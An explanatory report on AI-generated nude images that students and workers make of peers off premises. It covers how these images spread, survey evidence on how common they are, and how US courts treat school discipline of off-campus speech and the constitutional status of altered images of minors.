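# Who can act when AI-generated nude images of classmates or colleagues are made off premises

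## How AI-generated nude images of peers are made and spread

An AI-generated intimate image is a realistic nude or sexual image of a real, identifiable person, made or altered with AI without that person's consent. News reports usually call these images deepfake nudes. Researchers often class them as non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which also covers real photographs shared against the subject's wishes. Over the past few years, students have begun making such images of classmates and teachers, and workers have begun making them of colleagues, with software that people can use without training.

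Someone can make these images entirely off premises, meaning away from the school's or employer's grounds, devices and events and outside its hours. But the people who see the image share a classroom or office with the person it depicts. Schools, employers, the police and the online platforms that carry the file each have their own rules about when they may act and when they must. Which rules apply depends a lot on how far the image has spread and who knows about it.

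### From a clothed photo to a fake nude

People faked nudes before AI, but the earlier methods took time and expertise and the results tended to look crude, according to Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), a survey report from a US nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse. A nudify tool is an app, site or bot that turns an ordinary photo of a clothed person into a fake nude without requiring that expertise. Sergio Alexander, a researcher at Texas Christian University, told Hollingsworth (2026), in *Rise of deepfake cyberbullying poses a growing problem for schools*, that people now need no "technical expertise whatsoever".

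The tool uses an image generator, a program trained on enormous numbers of pictures to produce new ones that pass for photographs. The program leaves the face, pose and background largely unchanged and fills the clothed area with an invented body, matched to the surrounding light and skin tone. That body is not based on the person's real one, but the face is their own, and classmates recognise it. Other tools put the person into a wholly synthetic scene or turn a still photo into a short clip. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 sexual fakes from an anonymous forum between late January and early March 2026, and about a third of them were videos.

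These images can be made from a school portrait or a holiday photo, even if the person shown has never taken or sent an intimate picture. The old advice to teenagers not to send nudes therefore gives no protection against this kind of image.

The generated image is an ordinary file, so each recipient gets a copy that the sender cannot take back. Disappearing messages offer very little protection, since a recipient can take a screenshot or photograph the screen with another phone. In a group chat, a single post reaches every member, and any of them can forward it to another chat. Deleting the original does not remove these copies. Alexander described pictures that go viral and then keep resurfacing, and victims who shut down because they see no way to prove the picture is fake.

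The best evidence on how these images are shared comes from *Survey Research on Student, Teacher, and Parent Experiences* (2024) by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights nonprofit in Washington. CDT asked 202 high-school students who had heard of a sexual deepfake at their school how people had shared it. The most common answer was social media, through a post or direct message, at 61%. Text messages, chat apps and showing someone a screen in person were each named by between 31% and 45%. Showing a screen is easy to underestimate because it leaves no copy or record on anyone else's device.

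### Four stages, from Saturday to Monday

The spread of an image falls into four stages, which an invented example makes easier to follow.

On a Saturday afternoon, a student at home uses his own phone to make a fake nude of a classmate from a photo she has posted. As long as he keeps the image to himself, usually nobody else knows about it. The company behind the tool may have the uploaded photo on its servers, and a parent might pick up the phone, but the school and the girl have no way of finding out. If she is under 18, US federal law already treats the file as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the current term for what many statutes call child pornography. He may therefore already have committed a crime that the police have no means of discovering.

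That evening he sends it privately to two friends. If the messaging company uses end-to-end encryption, it may not be able to see the image. Even a company that can see it will usually check it against a list of known abuse images, which is unlikely to include one made a few hours earlier. The school will learn of the image only if one of the friends tells an adult.

On Sunday one of the friends posts the image to a group chat of thirty classmates, and someone shares a screenshot in a second chat. The girl very likely hears of it now, and she may tell her parents. Everything has still happened off premises, but by nightfall the platform could know if someone reports the image, the police if her parents call them, and the school if her parents email the principal.

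On Monday morning a boy on the school bus shows the image to the row behind him. This is the first time anything has happened on school premises. This stage, in which the image is shown or used there, also includes taunting or threatening the girl with it. The driver may see it, and teachers may hear about it before lunch. Some cases reach this stage, as when AI-generated nudes spread around a Louisiana middle school in autumn 2025.

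An employee makes a nude image of a colleague at home on Saturday and sends it to two friends on the team. On Sunday it spreads through a private staff chat, and on Monday someone shows it around the break room on a phone. Like the school, the employer has no way to know about the image on Saturday, might hear about it on Sunday, and has an incident on its own premises on Monday.

Of the young people who told Thorn they had made AI-generated nude images, 26% had sent one to the person it depicted, so the target can be among the first to know.

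A victim may not tell anyone in authority, so an image can spread among students without any adult at the school hearing of it. Of the 82 people in Thorn's sample who knew that someone had made a deepfake nude of them, 48% had blocked the person online, 35% had reported the person to a platform, 34% had told a parent or another trusted relative, 23% had gone to school authorities and 21% had gone to the police. Teenagers went to their schools more often, at 34%, though that figure rests on 45 people. By comparison, 42% of young people who had never been through it thought they would tell the school, and 53% thought they would tell the police. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), which draws on its yearly survey of 1,000 people aged 9 to 17, found that preteens were less likely than in past years to tell anyone or get in-person help after an online sexual experience,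 often out of fear of shame.

### What an institution may do and what it must do

Once an institution knows about an image, its power to act, for example by suspending a student, dismissing an employee or deleting a post, is separate from its legal duties. Those duties can include investigating harassment it knows about, reporting suspected child abuse, or taking a picture down on request. People often confuse power with duty, most often when a parent asks why the school "can't do anything".

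Suppose the girl's mother in the example emails the principal on Sunday to describe what is in the group chat. Whether a US public school may punish the boy for something he did at home is contested under free-speech law. Even if the school can't punish him, the principal may have a duty to report suspected abuse and to respond to harassment that follows the girl into school. By contrast, a private employer in most US states may dismiss a worker for what he did outside work, but it often has no duty to do so, at least until the colleague's working conditions suffer.

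An institution's duties mostly begin when someone there knows or ought to know about the conduct. Its powers mostly depend on a link between the conduct and the institution, which lawyers call a nexus. That link is weak for conduct on a Saturday afternoon, obvious for conduct on the bus, and disputed for conduct on a Sunday. From September 2026, national guidance in England requires schools to treat an AI-generated sexual image of a child as a safeguarding incident, just as they would a real photograph, according to Schools Week's *Quarter of teachers report pupils use AI to generate sexual images*.

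### Who makes the images, and of whom

In Thorn's survey of 1,200 people, 2% (24 people) said they had used technology to create deepfake nudes of someone else. Percentages from such a small group are hints at best, but hardly anyone else has questioned people who make these images. Of the 24, 74% had made images of women or girls. More had depicted adults (62%) than minors (36%), but respondents were as old as 20, so some of those adults could well have been classmates. Some gave curiosity or arousal as their reason. One 14-year-old boy wanted revenge on someone who had bullied him, and an 18-year-old woman did it on a dare.

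Accounts from students and teachers are consistent with an offence among peers. Of the 202 students in CDT's survey who knew of a sexual deepfake, 74% said a student had shared it and 79% said it depicted a student. Of the 103 teachers who had heard of one, 58% said it showed a student and 43% said it showed a teacher, an administrator or another member of staff.

Survey evidence is mixed on whether women are disproportionately the targets, which is the usual view and the one taken by *Mapping the Burden* (2026), a Harvard white paper on how survivors report such images. In CDT's survey of students, 51% had heard of more cases with female subjects and 14% of more with male ones, but 70% of girls and only 37% of boys said they had heard of more female victims. When Thorn asked people about themselves, men and boys reported being targets as often as women and girls did, at 7% each. The highest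 rates, both 10%, were among boys of 13 and 14 and women of 18 to 20. The figure for the younger boys comes from 146 respondents, so only about fifteen reported being targets, and Thorn called for more research on it. One possible but untested explanation is that the figure reflects blackmail by strangers, who often target boys, while school gossip is about girls.

Cui and colleagues studied forums where people ask strangers to make the pictures. In their sample, 55.8% of the items depicted people who were not celebrities, against 4.7% in earlier studies, and they read this as a move towards targets in users' own social circles. The shift is believable, but the comparison exaggerates it because one of the main sites in the earlier research allowed only celebrity targets. Their non-celebrity category, which includes online influencers with fewer than about 10,000 followers, also covers plenty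 of people the requester has never met.

Outsiders also make such images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, reported that criminals took pupils' pictures from a secondary school's website, turned them into abuse material and blackmailed the school.

### How common it is

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the misuse of AI for intimate images as well documented, while systematic data on its prevalence and severity remain limited. There are many surveys, but they measure different things.

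The most often quoted figure is already dated. It comes from a survey CDT ran from June to August 2024 about the 2023–24 school year, covering 1,316 students in grades 9 to 12, 1,006 teachers of grades 6 to 12 and 1,028 parents. The survey asked students whether they had heard about deepfakes being shared that imitated "someone associated with your school without their permission". It asked teachers about "incident(s) of deepfakes being shared that depict individuals associated with your school". Forty per cent of students and 29% of teachers said yes, but these figures cover every kind of deepfake, including harmless joke videos. For sexually explicit or intimate deepfakes, the figures were 15% of students, 11% of teachers and 7% of parents.

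The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) repeated its survey a year later with 1,030 students, 806 teachers and 1,018 parents, and published the results as *Hand in Hand* in October 2025. The trade outlet K-12 Dive reported that 36% of students knew of a deepfake problem at their school in 2024–25. That is four points lower than the year before, a drop about as large as chance could produce with samples of this size. The teachers' figure for sexual deepfakes nearly doubled to 21%, according to a CDT newsletter. Sampling error cannot explain that increase, but a change in the question could.

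Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 between 27 September and 7 October 2024, and weighted the results to match the census. Six per cent said that, to the best of their knowledge, someone had used technology to create deepfake nudes of them. Thirteen per cent personally knew someone who had been a target while under 18. In *More Teens Than You Think Have Been ‘Deepfake’ Targets* (Banerji, 2025), Melissa Stroebel, Thorn's head of research, said this meant at least one student in every classroom. That is right as an average, but cases cluster, with several girls targeted in one year group at a time, so many classrooms will have none and some will have more than one.

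The nearest equivalent for England is a 2026 poll by Teacher Tapp, an app that asks teachers daily questions. Schools Week published the results without the sample size or question wording. Among secondary teachers, 23% were aware of a pupil at their school creating a sexual image or video of another pupil, 19% said that classmates had received it, and 12% said that pupils had targeted a member of staff. Among primary teachers, 3% knew of a pupil targeting another pupil. The figure for English heads was higher, but it came from a survey that combined misuse, manipulation and attempted blackmail by anyone, not only pupils, as reported in *Two in five heads deal with manipulated pupil images* (Lucas, 2026).

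Two other surveys produced much higher figures than Thorn's 6%. Audacy's *Deepfake nudes have victimized one-third of teens* covers a George Mason University study in the journal PLOS One, in which more than a third of 557 Americans aged 13 to 18 said that someone had used AI to make sexual images of them without consent. CSBA's *New survey highlights teen struggles with AI-generated sexually explicit material* covers a survey by Common Sense Media, a children's media group, in which almost a quarter of teens had seen AI-generated sexual material showing themselves or someone they knew.

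Survey estimates differ partly because CDT asked whether people had heard of a case, while Thorn asked whether it had happened to them. If one boy at a school of 1,000 makes images of three girls and the whole school hears about it, 100% of students would answer yes to CDT and 0.3% would answer yes to Thorn. School size also affects how many people have heard of a case. In CDT's 2024 survey, 17% of teachers in larger schools had heard of a sexual deepfake, compared with 4% in smaller ones, perhaps only because larger schools have more people it could happen to. CDT also asked about one school year, while Thorn asked about a person's whole life. Adults hear about fewer cases than students do. In *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared*, Banerji (2026) used new survey data from the EdWeek Research Center showing that many American educators are not well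 versed in the risk of deepfakes, so counts that rely on what teachers notice are probably low.

None of this explains the gap between 6% and more than a third, since both are shares of young people reporting on themselves. If a third of American teenagers were targets, more than 15% of high-school students would probably have heard of a sexual deepfake at their school in a year, and more than 13% of Thorn's sample would probably know a victim. Thorn's 6% looks like the safer guide to the order of magnitude as of late 2024. The gap most likely comes from differences in how the teams recruited teenagers and phrased their questions. Reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children don't settle the question either. Hollingsworth gives the center's count of AI-generated abuse images as 4,700 in 2023 and 440,000 in the first half of 2025, but that total includes material from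 adult offenders anywhere and doesn't show how much of it classmates made.

All these counts depend on someone other than the maker knowing about the images, whether students who have heard of them, teachers who know of them or targets who have found out. Had the boy in the example stopped on Saturday afternoon, no student, teacher or parent would have had anything to tell CDT, and the girl would have truthfully told Thorn that no one had done this to her. An image sent only to two friends is hardly more likely to be counted. The only way to count such images is to ask the makers. When Thorn did, 27% said they had never shared the images with anyone, 65% said they had shared them in some way and 8% preferred not to answer. That 27% is six or seven people. They were admitting to something that may be a crime, in a survey that reached under-18s through their parents, so the true share could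 easily be larger. Thorn concluded that its 6% is probably an underestimate, but no survey so far gives a basis for estimating by how much.

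## When a public school may punish off-campus speech

The constitutional right to free speech largely determines whether a public school in the United States may punish a student for something done off campus. The rulings that set the tests concern jokes, insults and threats, mostly on Snapchat and Instagram, and none involved an AI-generated image. A court would still start from those rulings in a case about an image made off premises, unless it decided that the image was not protected speech.

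### Why the First Amendment binds public schools only

The First Amendment stops the government from punishing people for most of what they say, write or post. It applies to public schools because courts apply it to states and their local bodies as well as to Congress. In *Mahanoy Area School District v. B. L.* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court's leading case on off-campus speech, Justice Samuel Alito wrote a separate opinion agreeing with the outcome, in which he described a public school that regulates speech as "an arm of the State".

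The First Amendment generally does not stop a private school from expelling a student over a post, because the school is not part of the state. Any protection the student has comes from the enrolment contract or state law. California, for example, gives similar speech rights to students at private high schools, with an exemption for religious ones. Public colleges are bound by the First Amendment too, but Alito did not read *Mahanoy* as covering their students, who are older and more independent.

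The First Amendment limits what a public school may do, but the authority to suspend or expel comes from state law and the school's own code. A punishment that the Constitution would allow can still fail if no rule authorizes it.

### Tinker's two grounds

Courts begin with *Tinker v. Des Moines Independent Community School District* (1969). School officials learned that several students planned to wear black armbands to protest the Vietnam War, banned the armbands, and suspended students who refused to remove them. The Supreme Court ruled for the students. A few classmates had made hostile remarks outside the classroom, but the armbands had not disrupted any lessons. The Court held that students keep their free-speech rights at school, but that a school may act against speech that "materially disrupts classwork", causes "substantial disorder" or involves "invasion of the rights of others".

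Schools have two separate grounds for punishing off-campus speech, and they mostly rely on substantial disruption. They don't have to wait for the disruption to happen. In *Kutchinski v. Freeland Community School District* (2023), the Sixth Circuit explained that a reasonable forecast is enough because officials would otherwise have to choose between letting the disruption occur and violating the Constitution. The Sixth Circuit is a federal appeals court whose rulings bind lower federal courts only in the states it covers. The forecast must be based on facts. In *Tinker*, the Supreme Court refused to accept "undifferentiated fear or apprehension", or a wish to avoid the discomfort that comes with an unpopular opinion.

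Invasion of the rights of others is the vaguer ground. *Tinker* mentions the right of other students "to be secure and to be let alone", but courts have never settled how far that right goes. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged this in *Chen v. Albany Unified School District* (2022), adding only that the speech must do more than offend a listener. It drew on its earlier decision in *C.R. v. Eugene School District* (2016), which concerned sexual harassment of particular students, and reasoned that such harassment threatens the target's sense of physical and emotional security. This ground could matter a good deal when a victim suffers quietly and classes are not disrupted.

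Later decisions let schools punish some speech without proving either ground: lewd talk at a school assembly, promotion of drug use on a school outing, and speech that looks as if the school endorsed it, such as an article in the school newspaper. These exceptions don't cover what students say on their own time. The U.S. Supreme Court has said that the First Amendment would have protected the student in the assembly case if he had given the same speech in a public forum outside school. A school therefore has no special power over a student's own-time post just because it is vulgar or sexual.

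### What changes off campus

For half a century the Supreme Court left open whether *Tinker* applied outside school. It answered the question in a case from Mahanoy City, Pennsylvania. A student, B.L., tried out for varsity cheerleading at the end of her first year of high school and got a place on the junior team instead. That weekend, at a convenience store, she posted two images on Snapchat, where about 250 friends could see them for 24 hours. One showed her and a friend with raised middle fingers and a caption that swore at school, softball, cheerleading and everything else. The other complained about having to spend a year on the junior team. Someone who saw the posts photographed them and shared the pictures, which soon reached a coach. The coaches suspended B.L. from the squad for a year.

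B.L. and her parents sued and won. The Third Circuit went further than the trial judge, holding that *Tinker* does not apply off campus and that schools therefore have no special power there. The digital-rights group EFF had urged that position. The Supreme Court upheld B.L.'s victory 8–1 but rejected the Third Circuit's rule.

Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, gave three reasons why schools have less leeway to regulate off-campus speech. Parents are normally responsible for a child off campus, so the school can rarely claim to stand in their place (*in loco parentis*). A school that controlled speech both on and off campus would control everything a student said 24 hours a day, and might silence some kinds of speech altogether. Public schools themselves also have an interest in protecting unpopular opinions, because they are where future citizens learn how democratic argument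 works.

Schools have less leeway to regulate speech off campus, but they still have some. Breyer listed kinds of off-campus behaviour that may call for a school to step in, and the first is "serious or severe bullying or harassment targeting particular individuals". The others are threats aimed at teachers or students, breaches of the rules on schoolwork and online classes, and hacking of school security devices. He said that a school's interests can remain significant in these situations, but not that the school always wins. He declined to define "off campus" or set a general rule, and left the rest to future cases.

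B.L.'s case was easy by comparison. She had criticised the school in crude terms, outside school hours and from her own phone, without naming the school or abusing anyone in it. The evidence of disruption was limited to five or ten minutes of an algebra class over a couple of days and some upset cheerleaders. When a lawyer asked one of the coaches whether she had any other reason to expect disruption, the coach said no.

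Alito's concurrence, which Justice Neil Gorsuch joined, gives lower courts more guidance. He thought consent was the only plausible reason a teenager should lose any free-speech rights by enrolling in a public school. Parents give the school only the authority it needs to do its job. On that view, speech during homework, online lessons or the ride to school is close to speech in class, and abuse on the walk to school may be too. A school can almost never punish opinions on politics or religion that a student does not aim at anyone there. Between these cases are threats, mockery of teachers, and hurtful remarks about other students. Alito thought the last group was perhaps the hardest. Bullying is a serious problem, he wrote, but it is difficult to define precisely enough for a rule about speech. Justice Clarence Thomas, the lone dissenter, would have let the suspension stand.

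### Two cases that schools won

The Ninth Circuit decided *Chen* eighteen months after *Mahanoy*. During the 2016–17 school year, a student at Albany High School in California set up a private Instagram account for jokes he knew others would find offensive. He admitted about 13 followers and turned others away. Some posts made fun of a classmate's braces or weight. Others were racist attacks on Black classmates. He drew nooses around the necks of a basketball player and her coach, set a photo of a classmate beside one of a gorilla, and after an argument with a Black student wrote that he was close to bringing his rope to school on Monday. Another student, Chen, was less involved. He photographed a Black classmate during a lesson for a mocking post, and he liked or praised some of the other posts.

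The account stayed private for about four months. Then, one weekend, a follower showed the basketball player some of the posts. On Monday another girl borrowed a follower's phone, saying she had to call her mother, and photographed more posts in the restroom. About ten students gathered, several crying or yelling, and missed their next class. Students asking for help overwhelmed the counsellors. Some of the targets' grades fell, and the parents of one withdrew her from the school. The school suspended both boys, and the board expelled the one who ran the account. A federal judge blocked the other boy's expulsion hearing.

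Both boys argued that the school had no business punishing what they had posted privately, off campus. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the school, using a test that it had devised before *Mahanoy*. Judges look for a sufficient nexus between the speech and the school, and in doing so they consider:

- how much harm the speech did to the school, or was likely to do;
- whether the speaker could reasonably have foreseen that it would reach the school and affect it;
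- how closely its content and context relate to the school.

The boy who ran the account said he never meant his targets to see it. The judges thought this did not settle the matter, because anyone who can see a post can copy it or show it to others. They accepted that a school cannot punish a post merely because it reaches campus, since B.L.'s post had reached campus too. But the posts in *Chen* amounted to severe harassment of particular classmates, which *Mahanoy* lists among the off-campus behavior that may call for school regulation, and the evidence clearly showed harm. The judges added that a school that ignored such abuse might itself be sued for tolerating a racially hostile environment.

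The trial judge held that the school could not discipline four other students connected with the account who had sued, because they had neither created a substantial risk of disruption nor interfered with anyone's rights. That part of the ruling was not before the appeals court.

The main difficulty in *Kutchinski* was deciding how much a student must do before he shares the blame for other students' posts. Late one Friday night in May 2019, a student in Freeland, Michigan, created an Instagram account in the name of his biology teacher. His only post was harmless enough. He then gave the password to two friends, who posted sexual jokes about the teacher's family and about another teacher, insulted a disabled student, and described in detail how they would kill a football coach. They tagged two of the staff members. The account's creator saw the posts, joked about them and helped to accept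 18 followers. By Monday people across the school were talking about the account, and he deleted it at lunchtime after friends told him to. The school eventually suspended him for ten days.

His father sued, arguing in part that the school was punishing the boy for other people's words. The Sixth Circuit disagreed, holding that a student who "causes, contributes to, or affirmatively participates in" harmful speech is responsible for it. The boy had opened the account, shared the password and laughed along. The judges cited a First Circuit case about bullying on a hockey team, which said that children who cheer while a friend robs a smaller child of his lunch money are not blameless. They classed the posts as severe harassment and found that the school had reasonably forecast disruption. They thought disruption had arguably occurred, since students had whispered about the posts all day, one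 of the targeted teachers had cried in class, and several others had reported disturbances.

### Cases that went the students' way

*C1.G v. Siegfried* (Tenth Circuit, 2022) involved a student at a public high school near Denver. On a Friday evening in 2019, he photographed friends in a thrift shop trying on wigs and hats, including one that resembled Second World War military headgear. He posted the picture on Snapchat with a caption that joked about exterminating Jews, then deleted it a few hours later and apologized. The district expelled him for a year. His family sued, and a federal judge dismissed the claim before *Mahanoy* was decided. In July 2022 the Tenth Circuit revived the suit and rejected the district's arguments about hate speech and disruption, according to Education Week's *Appeals Court Revives Student's Free Speech Suit Over Antisemitic Social Media Post* (2022). The caption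 was vile, but the boy had not aimed it at the school or any student.

New York schools must take into account the Second Circuit's October 2025 decision in *Leroy v. Livingston Manor Central School District*. In April 2021 a high-school senior posted a picture on Snapchat from the car park of a dance studio. It showed him lying beside a car with a grinning friend kneeling on his neck, with the caption "Cops got another". That day a jury had begun deliberating in the trial of Derek Chauvin, the police officer who killed George Floyd by kneeling on his neck. The senior testified that he did not notice the resemblance until angry messages arrived. He took the post down after about seven minutes and urged his friend to do the same, but another student had already taken a screenshot.

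The school got 23 emails. Teachers discussed the picture in class, administrators held a 15- to 20-minute assembly, students knelt in protest for nine minutes, and police officers stayed on the grounds all day. Local television covered the story. The district suspended the senior for several weeks and barred him from sports, the prom and graduation. He returned early after signing a contract of conduct, and a state judge later let him attend graduation. The trial court sided with the district because of the disruption.

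The Second Circuit reversed. Its judges took from *Mahanoy* an inquiry in three parts:

1. What kind of speech was it? The post was not obscene and contained no threat of violence, so the First Amendment would have protected an adult who posted it.
2. When, where and how did the student speak? He posted off campus, after hours, from his own phone, without mentioning the school or targeting anyone there. Many of his Snapchat friends were classmates, but that is true of most teenagers.
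3. What interest did the school have in punishing him? The judges considered three: teaching racial sensitivity, preventing disruption and protecting other students.

The judges found the school's interest in teaching racial sensitivity weak outside school hours, and noted that the district had other ways to teach it. The disruption was too small to justify the punishment, and much of it came from other people's decisions, including the district's decision to hold an assembly. Protecting students was the most serious of the three interests, because several had written that they felt unsafe. The court said schools may sometimes punish off-campus speech because it is threatening, even if it falls short of a criminal threat, but not because it is offensive. At the time, the district had justified the punishment by saying the picture was offensive, and the senior had not meant to threaten or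 bully anyone.

The March 2026 ruling in *C.B. v. Minooka*, by a single trial judge in Illinois, is more tentative. *Claim of Unconstitutional School Discipline for Snapchat Among Friends Can Go Forward*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that a student sent a friend a private Snapchat message mocking a classmate's English and telling the classmate to go back to wherever they came from. She asked the friend not to share it, but the classmate found out and reported it, and the school punished her. Judge Franklin Valderrama first dismissed her lawsuit, finding that the message threatened substantial disruption. He reinstated it on reconsideration, acknowledging that nothing in her complaint described any disruption. He also couldn't find at that stage that one private message to a third person was severe bullying. She has not yet won, and the school may still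 produce evidence of disruption, which decides most of these cases.

### What separates the wins from the losses

Whether the speech had an identifiable target best explains these results. The Albany and Freeland posts abused people whom everyone at the school could recognise. B.L. and the students in Colorado and New York insulted a cheerleading programme or made a repellent joke about a group, and the courts sided with all three. The Illinois message did have a target, so a target alone may not be enough to justify punishment. Severity also matters, and one sneering sentence is much less severe than months of posts with nooses or a description of how to kill a coach.

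Lawyers on the students' side accept much of this. In Education Week (2023), a lawyer from the free-speech group FIRE said that *Kutchinski*, the Michigan case, had a level of "severity and disruption" missing from the case of his client, a Tennessee student suing over his punishment for off-campus posts. Another commentator, Hachiya, distinguished speech that clearly targets teachers with violent messages from speech that merely lampoons school officials.

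The link to the school is harder to define. B.L. wrote about her school and partly wanted schoolmates to see her post, yet that link was too weak. A small audience does not protect the speaker, since the school could discipline students over the Albany account, which had 13 followers, but B.L.'s school could not punish her for a post to 250. In the cases that schools won, the targets had to share classrooms and corridors with the people who had abused them. The speaker's role also matters. Setting up an account or encouraging its owner was enough for discipline, but the Albany trial judge ruled for four students whose involvement had done less harm.

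The amount of disruption explains little about whether a school wins. The school in Livingston Manor lost even though the speech led to an assembly, a protest, police on the grounds and a television report. Freeland's school won after whispering, a teacher in tears and some disturbed lessons, all within a school day or so. Different appeals courts decided these cases, so the judges may account for some of the difference. Still, a principal defending a punishment probably needs evidence of something other than uproar.

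### Whether an angry audience counts as disruption

An off-campus post can disrupt school only through other people, who see it, get upset, talk about it, or stay away. If their reactions count, a student's rights depend on how angry his classmates get. Lawyers call this a heckler's veto, because the people who object loudest decide what others may say. The school's lawyer in *Mahanoy* conceded the principle for opinions on public matters, telling the justices that if listeners riot over such an opinion, the school should punish the rioters.

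The Second Circuit majority in *Leroy* reasoned similarly. It read *Tinker* as mainly about disorder by the speakers themselves, and the senior had caused none at school. Judge Myrna Pérez agreed that the punishment was unconstitutional but rejected this part of the argument. She pointed out that the Supreme Court in *Tinker* had looked at how other students responded to the armbands and found that they barely had. If reactions never counted, *Tinker* could not apply off campus, and the Court held in *Mahanoy* that it sometimes does.

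She proposed a different safeguard, based on the speaker's state of mind. A school could punish off-campus speech that made students afraid and so less able to learn, provided the speaker intended this or was reckless, meaning he knew of a substantial risk and went ahead anyway. She took the recklessness standard from *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a Supreme Court case on criminal threats. The fear would also have to be reasonable in context. After a recent run of harassment against a school's few Black students, for instance, an incident that might otherwise seem merely crass could be frightening. She thought *Leroy* was a very close case, but the senior had deleted the post as soon as he understood the reaction, and the district itself had treated him as careless rather than malicious.

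The two sides are closer than they look. The majority answered in a footnote that speech making students feel unsafe is "entirely different" from speech that merely provokes them. They would treat safety as an interest separate from lost teaching time, one that might justify discipline even without any immediate disturbance. That moves the argument from *Tinker*'s disruption ground to its other ground, the rights of other students. They did not adopt Pérez's rule about state of mind because they could decide the case without it.

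In *Chen*, the boy who ran the account argued that disciplining him amounted to a heckler's veto, and compared his posts to a swastika displayed at a Nazi rally, which the First Amendment protects. The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument for two reasons. His classmates were the targets of his abuse, not hecklers objecting to an opinion, and the school had to protect them. He had also described the posts as juvenile humour meant to entertain his friends, so by his own account he had no opinion to express. Under the ruling, students may voice offensive views but may not spread severe personal abuse in a form that could easily reach its target.

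## Applying the speech rules to a fake nude made at home

A student suspended from school over an AI-generated intimate image can bring the same free-speech claim that B.L. brought over her Snapchat posts. The court would first have to decide whether the First Amendment protects the image at all. The U.S. Supreme Court took that step in *Mahanoy*, checking that B.L.'s posts were neither obscene nor "fighting words" (insults likely to start a fight) before it weighed the school's reasons for punishing her. If the image falls into an unprotected category, the school need not prove disruption, but it still needs a rule that covers what the student did. Whether the image is protected depends mainly on whether the person in it is under 18, and partly on where in the country the school is.

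### Altered images of real children

The Supreme Court put child sexual abuse material outside the First Amendment in *New York v. Ferber* (1982), a case about selling films of young boys. The Fifth Circuit summarized the reasons in *United States v. Mecham* (2020): states have a compelling interest in children's physical and psychological well-being, every copy of an abuse image is a lasting record that adds to the harm, a ban on sales removes a reason to make more, and the images have next to no value as expression. Prosecutors do not have to show that the material is obscene, which is much harder to prove. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court also let states punish people for possessing such material at home.

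Much of this fits a fake nude badly, because nobody abused the child to produce it. In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to computer-made images in two provisions. One covered pictures that appeared to show a minor, even if no real child was involved. The Court struck it down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), because making such pictures harms no child. The other covered pictures of real, identifiable children altered so that they appeared to be engaged in sexual conduct. Nobody in the case had challenged that provision, and the Court left its validity open, saying only that altered images affect real children and are in that sense "closer to the images in *Ferber*". A nudify tool starts from a real girl's photo, so its output belongs with the altered pictures.

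Three federal appeals courts have since held that such pictures have no First Amendment protection. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Hotaling* (2011), a man had pasted the faces of girls he knew onto the nude bodies of adults. JJIE, a news site about juvenile justice, reported no evidence that he had shared the images, but the judges thought the girls were still at risk of psychological harm.

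*Doe v. Boland* (2012) arose from images that Boland, an expert witness, made for a courtroom demonstration. He took two children's pictures from a stock photography website and put their faces on the bodies of adults performing sex acts, to show that people accused of possessing child pornography might not have known what they were looking at. The children's parents sued, and the Sixth Circuit upheld an award of $150,000 for each child, even though both sides agreed that the children did not know about the images. According to Justia's summary of the case, Boland could have made his point with pictures of adults or of children who did not exist.

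*Mecham* has the fullest reasoning. The defendant had put his four granddaughters' faces on pictures of adults to get back at his family for cutting him off. He argued that only images recording real abuse lose protection. He relied on *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a case about videos of animal cruelty, in which the Supreme Court had called child pornography a special case because its market is tied to the abuse of children. The Fifth Circuit answered that since *Ferber* the Supreme Court had also relied on harm to a child's reputation and emotions, and was unlikely to have dropped that reason in a paragraph of a case about animals. The judges also pointed out that older bans cover lewd pictures taken without abuse, including those from a hidden bathroom camera, and Mecham's rule would have undone those bans too. They held that an altered image is unprotected because it shows an identifiable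 child. On that reasoning, it makes no difference whether the body came from an adult model or an image generator.

The Eighth Circuit disagreed on this point in *United States v. Anderson* (2014). A man had sent his 11-year-old half-sister, over Facebook, a sexual picture of two adults with her face added. The judges read *Stevens* to mean that the picture fell outside the unprotected category because nobody had abused a child to make it. They then applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, under which the government must show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and goes no further than necessary. They upheld the conviction, reasoning that such a picture harms the child directly and that nothing short of forbidding him to send it would have protected her.

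The Supreme Court declined to hear Mecham's appeal, so the disagreement stands. For schools, it mostly affects how much they have to prove. A principal in Texas, Louisiana, Michigan or New York can start by assuming that a sexually explicit fake of a minor is not protected speech. A principal in Minnesota or Nebraska would have to show that punishing the student was necessary to protect the girl, which is probably not hard once he has sent the picture to someone.

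The law is less clear on a plain nude. The federal definition requires sexually explicit conduct, which includes a "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals but not every naked picture. The boy's lawyer could argue that an image of a girl simply standing there falls outside the definition, in which case the rulings on altered images would not apply directly. State law won't always settle the matter. Jason (2025), in *The First Amendment and Child Exploitation*, found that states treat altered images of children differently and that some don't address them at all. That gap hinders a prosecutor more than a principal, because an image can lack First Amendment protection even in a state that has not made it a crime.

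### Keeping an image at home

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone for having obscene films in his own home. In *Osborne*, the Court refused to extend that protection to abuse images of real children. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), had to decide which rule applies to obscene AI-generated pictures of children who do not exist. Prosecutors allege that Anderegg made hundreds of these pictures on his laptop and sent some to a minor on Instagram, but they concede that the charged images show no actual child.

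The court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge because the Supreme Court had rejected each of the government's arguments in 2002. The charges of producing and distributing the images, and of sending them to a minor, remain. All three judges expressed misgivings about applying a 2002 ruling to current image generators, and two wrote separately to say that guidance from the Supreme Court would help.

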